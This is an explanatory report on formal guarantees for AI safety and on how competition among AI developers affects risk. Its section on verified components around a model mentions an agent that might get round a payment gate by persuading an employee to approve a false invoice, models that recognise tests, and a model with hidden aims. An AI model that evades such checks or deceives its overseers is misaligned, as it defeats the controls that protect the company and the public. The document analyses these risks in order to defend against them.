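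This protects against very small changes. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's colour values, which range from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one value by 64% of its range, or all of them by less than half a step on the usual 256-step scale. A sticker on the sign would be a much larger change. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer, such as classifying the stop sign as a speed limit, can be certified too.

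More noise increases the certified radius $R$, which is proportional to $s$, as long as the classifier still recognises the picture. But noise also hides detail, which makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter measured both effects in 2019 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An ordinary network of the type they used classifies about 76% of these photographs correctly.

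| Noise level | Correct on the original picture | Correct and certified to 0.5 | Correct and certified to 1.0 | Correct and certified to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

Researchers have since improved this trade-off between safety and performance. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a ready-made denoising model to remove most of the noise from each picture before passing it to a stronger classifier, and certified 71% of photographs to a distance of 0.5. DensePure raised that to about 78% by denoising each copy many times. Part of the improvement since 2019 comes from better classifiers rather than better certification.

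The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the $3/n$ rule gives a lower bound of 99.7%, and with a noise level of 0.5 the radius is 1.37. With 100,000 copies the radius is 2.0, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by less than half. At a thousandth of a second per copy, the larger sample takes 100 seconds, far too long for a car approaching a junction. At 95% confidence, as many as one certificate in 20 could be wrong, which is why researchers usually use 99.9%.

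### How large a network researchers can verify

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every allowed input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. It had an early success with ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones that used 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "turn left". In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances, the networks they checked never indicate that there is no conflict. They also found an input for which a network broke another rule the designers had expected to hold.

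Each network has only 300 neurons, but each neuron can be on or off, which allows about $10^{90}$ combinations. That is too many to check individually, so a verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for a whole region of inputs. Where the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the region into smaller pieces. Some of the 2017 proofs took more than a day, while current tools finish most of them in seconds.

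Researchers compare tools for proving properties of neural networks in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025. The largest networks in its benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For VGG-16, the task is to prove that specified changes to a photograph's pixels can't change the label, and the best tools have done this for some photographs. The language model Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16.

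Networks that control physical systems are harder to verify than other networks of the same size, because each output changes the next input and the uncertainty builds up. A 2026 competition for verifying these networks had 12 problems and only four participating tools.

Faster computers alone won't extend these proofs to chatbots, because nobody has defined a harmful answer as precisely as we can define a limit on pixel changes.

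### The Theorem project and seL4

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster because AI models can now write them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about all inputs up to a set size and proved those statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that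 size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

Trying to prove these statements also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

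A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, which nobody will read, so a separate program called Rocq checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the AI model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Mathematicians rely on the same arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of roughly 17 million lines of code for a checker called Lean. The core of Lean exists in several independently written versions, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

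Before AI, this work took a great deal of labor. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Comparing seL4 with the Theorem project exaggerates the saving, because the seL4 team proved that the program meets its specification, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. A closer comparison is the verification of the Signal messenger's protocol. According to Inc. Russia, an AI tool did this in half a day for less than $500, while a similar job had once taken three specialists five months.

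As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the main difficulty (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to work out the specification from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it which rule to check (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

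June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, said that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code (both reported by Inc. Russia).

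The Theorem project verified ordinary software, such as image decoders, for which a crash has an exact definition. Claude wrote the proofs, but they don't cover the behaviour of an AI model, so they are not evidence that Claude itself is safe.

Researchers can prove a few things about a large model's output. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. A regulator could use it to confirm that customers are getting the model that evaluators tested. However, it would work equally well to prove which model generated a harmful reply. FlashProve also takes about 72 times as much computation as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

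### The case for demanding proof before release

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. In their view, testing can't meet that standard because it can't show that no failures remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Models can also recognise tests, and attackers look for the inputs that testers missed, which a valid proof would cover.

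They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their call for theory more than it supports a demand for proof, because engineers also rely on wide safety margins and regular inspections.

A guarantee also requires the developer to write down its assumptions. If a carmaker's proof assumes that pedestrians never run faster than 10 miles per hour, a regulator or a parents' group can object before the car is on the road. The assumptions behind test results are much harder to challenge, since the developer may not know what they are.

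The last argument is that a guarantee may cost less over many models, because a developer has to repeat its tests for every new model but may be able to reuse a specification and a verifier. Suppose that tests cost $2 million per model, while a specification and verifier cost $30 million to develop and $500,000 to apply to each model. The guarantee becomes cheaper after 20 models. This assumes that the specification still fits the twentieth model, which may have abilities that nobody considered when the specification was written.

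### Three objections

Harm is hard to specify. Advice to take aspirin is safe for most people but dangerous for someone on blood thinners, so a rule against harmful advice would need a model of everyone who might read the advice. Developers can substitute something measurable, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system may then satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this is a serious difficulty, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the developer wants, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. The experiment with the 21 bugs suggests that AI still needs a lot of human help with this.

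World models are also incomplete. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that mathematical proofs can give strong guarantees about programs but not about the physical world, which is too complex to model and measure precisely enough. He also doubted that AI would help much with this in time. AI has since made it far easier to prove things about software, but not to model people, economies or living cells.

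One reply is that a world model can allow for every plausible human behaviour instead of predicting which will occur, and the verifier can check the system against all of them. A driverless car's model could allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment. But to guarantee that it never hits anyone, the car would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. A guarantee reduces performance more when the developer assumes less about the world.

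Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated dangerous plan, the world must be predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker, because carrying out one plan only requires predicting that plan's results, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try.

The most practical objection is that the requirement may amount to a ban. No developer can currently prove that a frontier model won't cause serious harm, so demanding such a proof would stop every release. Some supporters would accept a ban on the most dangerous systems, because they think nobody should release something that could kill millions of people until it has been shown to be safe. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to stop testing, that position makes sense if the expected harm exceeds what the public would lose by waiting, perhaps for many years. That condition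 is unlikely to hold for a model that mostly writes e-mails and computer programs.

A regulator could ask for a bound on the risk instead of a proof. Ordinary testing can establish such a bound for common, minor failures. But no test is long enough to show that a catastrophe will happen no more than once in a million years of use, so the developer again needs a trustworthy world model.

### How ARIA's programme changed

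The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

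In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. The agency moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA later also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems, though existing projects continued. The programme had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events disproved this. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones.

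Nora Ammann, the new director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme, the best-funded attempt to make a guarantee a condition of deployment, no longer relies on governments agreeing to one. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA changed course partly because AI was getting better at writing proofs, so the change does not show that proofs are impractical.

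### Guarantees for the parts around a model

Developers can already get useful guarantees by verifying a small component instead of the AI model. Ammann describes one such design for physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In a factory, a neural network could move a robot arm while the monitor repeatedly calculates whether the arm can still stop before it reaches a worker. If the margin gets too small, a simple backup controller applies the brakes. The engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, but not the neural network. The drawback is that the arm will sometimes stop when there is no danger.

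According to Ammann, seL4 and other verified components also withstood attacks in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Specialists spent long periods trying to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

A company could protect itself in the same way from an agent that pays its invoices. Suppose a short program automatically releases payments of up to $1,000 to suppliers on an approved list, with a limit of $20,000 a day, and sends everything else to a person. The developer proves that no sequence of requests from the agent can get around these limits. The agent could still pay $900 to the wrong supplier on the list, but if staff would notice a problem within three days, the company could lose at most $60,000 through automatic payments. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day and 5% of them need a person, who spends five minutes on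 each, these reviews take 50 minutes of staff time a day.

The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to pay. Such assumptions can fail, as they did before July's attack on Hugging Face. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. An agent might also persuade an employee to approve a false invoice. The company should therefore ask for the list of assumptions along with the proof, and pay specialists to attack those assumptions.

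A regulator could apply the same approach to dangerous equipment that AI can operate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine would not make a listed sequence, whether the order came from a person, a safe model or a model with hidden aims. The proof would not cover a new pathogen that was not on the list, so the regulator would still need to test what the model can design.

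## How rivals respond when one developer adds safeguards

If a company sends every payment its agent makes through a verified gate, a rival that skips the gate may be able to sell a faster agent. A rival could instead copy the gate. If the safeguard is a research advance that everyone can use, both companies may deploy something more powerful than they would have risked without it. Most of what researchers know about these responses comes from mathematical models of races and one experiment.

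### A race that both sides can lose

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries racing to be first to use a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each country has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries. A country has a reason to wait because it can win without any risk if it reaches level 3.

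A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, losing the race lowers it by $e$, and winning leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues call $e$ "enmity". If enmity is 0.3, a country otherwise certain to lose would gamble on an attempt that either wins or causes a disaster, as long as the chance of disaster was below 30%.

In the low-enmity example, $e$ is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25% chance per period of moving up. The leader's weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time, wins 45% of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. The leader's strongest version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time. The countries' behaviour depends on how often the strongest version causes a disaster.

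| Disaster risk per attempt, strongest version | What the countries do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the strongest | 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy the strongest version immediately | 17% |

A safety advance that cuts the risk per attempt from 22% to 16% raises the total risk of disaster from 4% to 17%. At 22%, the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3 in about 43% of races. The two countries then face about a 9% chance of disaster, or 4% across all races. At 16%, the leader takes the full 16% risk at once. If its attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard also tries, which adds about one percentage point.

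A preliminary draft by Stafford and colleagues puts the two thresholds at about 17% and 20%. The published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the effect without these numbers, but solving the model with the draft's settings gives thresholds of 17% and 21% and the totals in the table. Where more than one pattern of behaviour is stable, the table shows the safest, so a real race with these settings could be less safe.

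### When the extra risk-taking stops

Below 17%, both countries already deploy the strongest version in every position, so making it safer can't lead them to deploy anything riskier. Each further advance reduces the total risk almost one for one. In this example, though, the total never gets back to 4%, because even if the strongest version became as safe as the weaker one, at 5% per attempt, the total would be slightly above 5%. A small advance that leaves the risk above the upper threshold has no effect, because nobody is using the strongest version.

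Greater enmity raises the thresholds, because countries that are desperate to win deploy the strongest version even when it is very dangerous. Safety advances are then more likely to help, but only because countries are already behaving so recklessly. Reducing enmity never raises the total risk in the model, so it is a more dependable remedy than a small technical advance.

The model behind Modeling Cooperation's web tool has a similar limit, called the performance boundary, beyond which any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. A developer at the boundary can't exchange extra safety for performance, so a safety advance always reduces risk. A more careful developer operates below the boundary and can make that exchange, so a small safety advance helps most reliably when developers care little about safety.

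Modeling Cooperation thinks a rise in total risk is very unlikely in practice. In its model, this requires an advance that helps at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. More often, developers give up part of the safety gain, and sometimes all of it. The countries in the other model probably react more sharply because they have so few options that a small change can tip them from waiting to deploying everything. AI developers can take many steps in between, such as admitting more users or giving an agent one more permission, so a partial loss of the safety gain is a better guess than a complete reversal.

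Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version of a technology safer, because competitors may then use it instead of the most powerful one.

### What people do when they fall behind

A safeguard that slows the leader also lets the laggard catch up. When enmity is low, this raises the risk because a country that was too far behind to compete now joins the race. When enmity is high, catching up can make the race safer, provided the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a decent chance of winning. A desperate laggard would risk using technology it barely understands, but once it has caught up, it can achieve the same performance more safely.

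Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

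A winner could still lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the other two. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

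The prize helps explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns about £1.18. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright. Even in the 90% group, that choice adds only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the player earns about £1.99 on average.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe almost doubled, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and could be due to chance.

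The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further behind had slightly lower estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

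The comparison between groups is also flawed, because the researchers added the 10% group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The experiment is some evidence that people match a rival's recklessness. It is weak evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and years to decide, and whose failures can harm people outside the race.

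### How much comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much each motive contributes to a race among three AI companies. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. At full speed, each company spends 50%, the race takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than measurements.

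Delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but each company accepts another month only if it reduces the danger by enough. The required reduction, in percentage points of cumulative hazard, is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies and $r$ is impatience, 0.25% a month. $\kappa$ is how strongly finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning, 7.5% a month, so a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. $\pi$ is the winner's share of the final value, set at one half. The total is 8.25 points: 0.25 from impatience, 0.5 from each company's disregard for the harm it does to the other two, and 7.5 from the contest. A rule that delayed all three companies equally would not change their chances of winning, so another month would be worthwhile for the group as a whole if it reduced the hazard by just 0.25 points.

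| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each also counts the harm to the other two | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

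In this model, if one company alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop that achieves about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. But if the prize were smaller relative to what each company keeps anyway, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

In Gan's model, companies also offset part of each safety improvement by racing faster. When he made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% if companies had kept their original speed. But they raised their research share to 61%, so the risk fell only to 66%. With the larger improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

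The contest's contribution is large partly because of how Gan built the model. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the contest's strength to produce that level of spending. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and harm to others do not explain. Its share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on which motive he removes first. It is 91% if he removes the contest first and 39% if he removes it second, an average of 65%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and harm to others becomes the larger cause.

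Gan's common rule serves the companies' interests, not the public's. He leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit people would lose by waiting 69 months for better AI. His results are more useful for comparing policies than for deciding how long a delay should be.

### If the assumptions change

Few markets are winner-takes-all. That assumption suits a decisive weapon better than a chatbot, since a chatbot's customers can switch to a newer model. When Gan halved the importance of speed in deciding the winner, the racing companies cut their research share to 8% and the risk fell to 49%. When he doubled it, they put all the computing power they could into research and the risk rose to 81%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small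 lead is more likely to decide them.

The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They found that above a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off if AGI arrives, and that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

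Stafford and colleagues first assumed that a disaster would harm everyone. When they changed their model so that a disaster harmed only the country that caused it, they found that safety advances could still backfire, because countries still wanted to win even though they no longer had a reason to deploy early just to stop a reckless rival.

A shared danger can also encourage restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares the percentage increase in a company's profits from further development with the added risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the company continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 5%, it prefers to stop, as long as its rival stops too.

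For both companies to stop racing, each must know what the other is doing. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs. The same can happen if each doubts that its rival would ever stop. Detecting a stop faster usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can backfire, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to maintain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety knowledge grows steadily. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. But if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

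Revealing competitors' positions in the race can be risky, because companies or countries that discover they are nearly level may cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that races are usually less risky when this information is public than when it is private. The main exception is a very hostile race in which cutting safety almost guarantees victory.

### Who should get cheaper computing power

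A government or cloud provider could influence a race between AI developers by changing the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. The safety tax, $\theta$, is roughly the percentage by which a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster fall for each 1% rise in performance, unless it also puts more computing power into safety.

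Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and falling prices let every developer quadruple both amounts. Performance doubles. The extra safety spending alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides those odds by $2^\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds improve by 41%. If $\theta$ is 1.5, the odds get 29% worse, and in that case raising the price of computing power for everyone would make the race safer.

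When the price can differ between developers, the best choice depends on what sets them apart.

| Situation | Whom to subsidise |
|---|---|
| The subsidy is large enough to leave rivals unable to compete | Any single developer |
| One developer is more productive, and the safety tax is high | The more productive one, if anyone |
| One is more productive, the tax is low, and any developer can cause a disaster | The less productive one |
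| One is more productive, and only the winner can cause a disaster | The more productive one, unless better performance itself makes systems much safer |
| One thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster | The one that thinks it is harder |
| One is only somewhat more cautious | No general answer |

A very large subsidy works because the developer can win without rushing and spend what is left on safety. This assumes that better performance has no value beyond winning. A modest subsidy for a slightly more cautious developer can backfire, because its rival may cut safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving many numerical examples but did not prove them. A government would rarely know $\theta$ well enough to use the middle rows of the table.

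### Liability, customers and common rules

Competition doesn't always make developers less careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. In Gan's model, making each company count the harm to its two rivals cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, even though the contest continues. Courts could go further and make companies pay for harm to the public. But liability deters least where the harm would be greatest, because no company can pay out more than it owns. Fines for unsafe development can apply before a disaster happens. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Han and co-authors in which fining unsafe development and rewarding safe development can both reduce risk, but only fines can suppress too much innovation.

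Customers who value safety lower the safety tax, because they don't consider an unsafe product a good one. Few people would buy a fast driverless car that often crashed. Suppose two developers split a market equally, and one adds a safeguard that slows its product. Among customers who don't care about safety, its share drops to 40%. If one customer in five insists on the safeguard, the developer gets all of those customers and 40% of the rest, or 52% of the market. Its rival, left with 48%, can get back to half by adding the safeguard too. If fewer than one customer in six insists on the safeguard, neither developer adds it, so a few large buyers, such as banks and government departments, could determine whether developers add it without a new law.

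A rule that binds every rival removes the fear of falling behind, and it doesn't depend on customers noticing the danger. In Gan's model, a common rule limited to 12 months of delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is a larger reduction than one company achieves by almost stopping its research while its rivals continue. Each company would still gain by secretly breaking the rule, so someone has to check how much computing power goes into research. A national rule also leaves foreign rivals free to continue.

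Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Gan estimates that if such audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, it would fall to 4%.

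## Estimating how far a requirement sets a developer or country back

A developer that spends a month meeting a requirement can lose much less than a month of its lead over rivals, although opponents of the requirement often assume it loses the full month. Some requirements delay a release without slowing research, and a rival that copies the leader also slows down when there is less to copy.

### The method

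An estimate takes four steps:

1. Find how many months the leader is ahead.
2. Work out whether the requirement delays research or only release, and by how long.
3. Subtract the time that rivals lose because they have less to copy.
4. Convert the remaining loss into sales or strategic position.

If the leader is $L$ months ahead, the requirement delays it by $d$ months, and rivals lose a share $s$ of that time too, the new lead is

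$$L - (1-s)\,d$$

A three-month delay cuts a developer's or country's seven-month lead to four months if rivals copy nothing and so lose no time. If the delay also sets rivals back by half as much, the lead falls to five and a half months. If it sets them back by the full three months, the lead stays at seven.

"Seven months behind" can mean two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level). Most published figures give the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one requires a forecast, but someone deciding whether to slow down needs that forecast. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the gap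 that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown.

### The American lead over China

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei put it at six to 12 months in November.

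The estimates differ partly because they count different models. AISI looked at Chinese models that anyone can download. Epoch dates each model by its public release, although American companies often use their best models internally for months first. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months for this internal use, which makes the full lead about nine months.

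ChinaTalk also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers would be about 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones if nobody copied. The estimate is based on the Americans having about 16 times as much computing power, and on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover half of this lead, 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

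A sixteen-fold difference in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as many chips, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much safety rules that use computing power would reduce the lead. A rule that took up half of American research's computing power would eventually shorten it by about three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2%. If that means 2% of computing power, the lead would shrink by about three days.

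The 13 months and the 6.5 months fit Epoch's measured gap, but the evidence on copying is thin. In one experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation works, but not how much of a frontier model's ability came from it. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers have made genuine innovations.

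ChinaTalk, however, suspects that 6.5 months is too low, because distillation is only one way a developer can benefit from following others. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less, and it knows which ideas are worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example from biology, where outsiders nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

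AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US currently leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies stopped completely, China would take longer than that to catch up, about a year, because it would have nothing new to copy.

### Why a release delay may leave the gap unchanged

If American companies kept working at full speed but held each new model for an extra six months of testing, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might not change much. Whether that is right depends on how copying works, so the table applies three possibilities to ChinaTalk's figures, in months. The public lead compares released models, and the full lead also counts unreleased American models.

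| | Public lead | Full lead if only releases wait | Full lead if research loses six months too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese developers follow the newest release at a fixed distance | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Copying closes half the distance to the newest release | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Chinese developers no longer need to copy | 1 | 9 | 3 |

ChinaTalk's argument corresponds to the second row. The third row uses a more literal reading of the Institute for Progress's "half". Working alone, Chinese developers would be about 13.5 months behind the newest American release. A six-month hold cuts that gap to 7.5 months, and copying halves the rest, leaving a public lead of just under four months.

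A release delay doesn't shrink the full lead in any of these cases. It can still cost the companies a lot of money, because customers can't buy unreleased models. A government worried about military use would care more about the full lead, provided it can use the unreleased models itself and nobody steals them. AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, and that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead, because China would have less to steal.

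The last row is the hardest case for anyone who wants to slow down, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may be trying to reach it. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two explanations from the press: fear of the White House, and Zhang's view that copying Claude can at best keep closing the gap and will hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. If ByteDance keeps pace without distillation, a release delay by American companies gives it six months without extra effort. The delay matters less if ByteDance first falls back because it gave up an easy source of progress.

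American companies are also trying to stop the copying. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic reports that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But Chinese developers seem to have copied most in coding, and ChinaTalk points out that they can still see a coding agent's actions when they run it, train on those actions, and check the resulting code by running tests.

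If the measures do stop rivals from copying, the public lead would grow towards 13 months. But a late release would then no longer slow rivals down, so a six-month hold would cut the lead to about seven months. A government therefore can't count on both having the longer lead and delays slowing its rivals.

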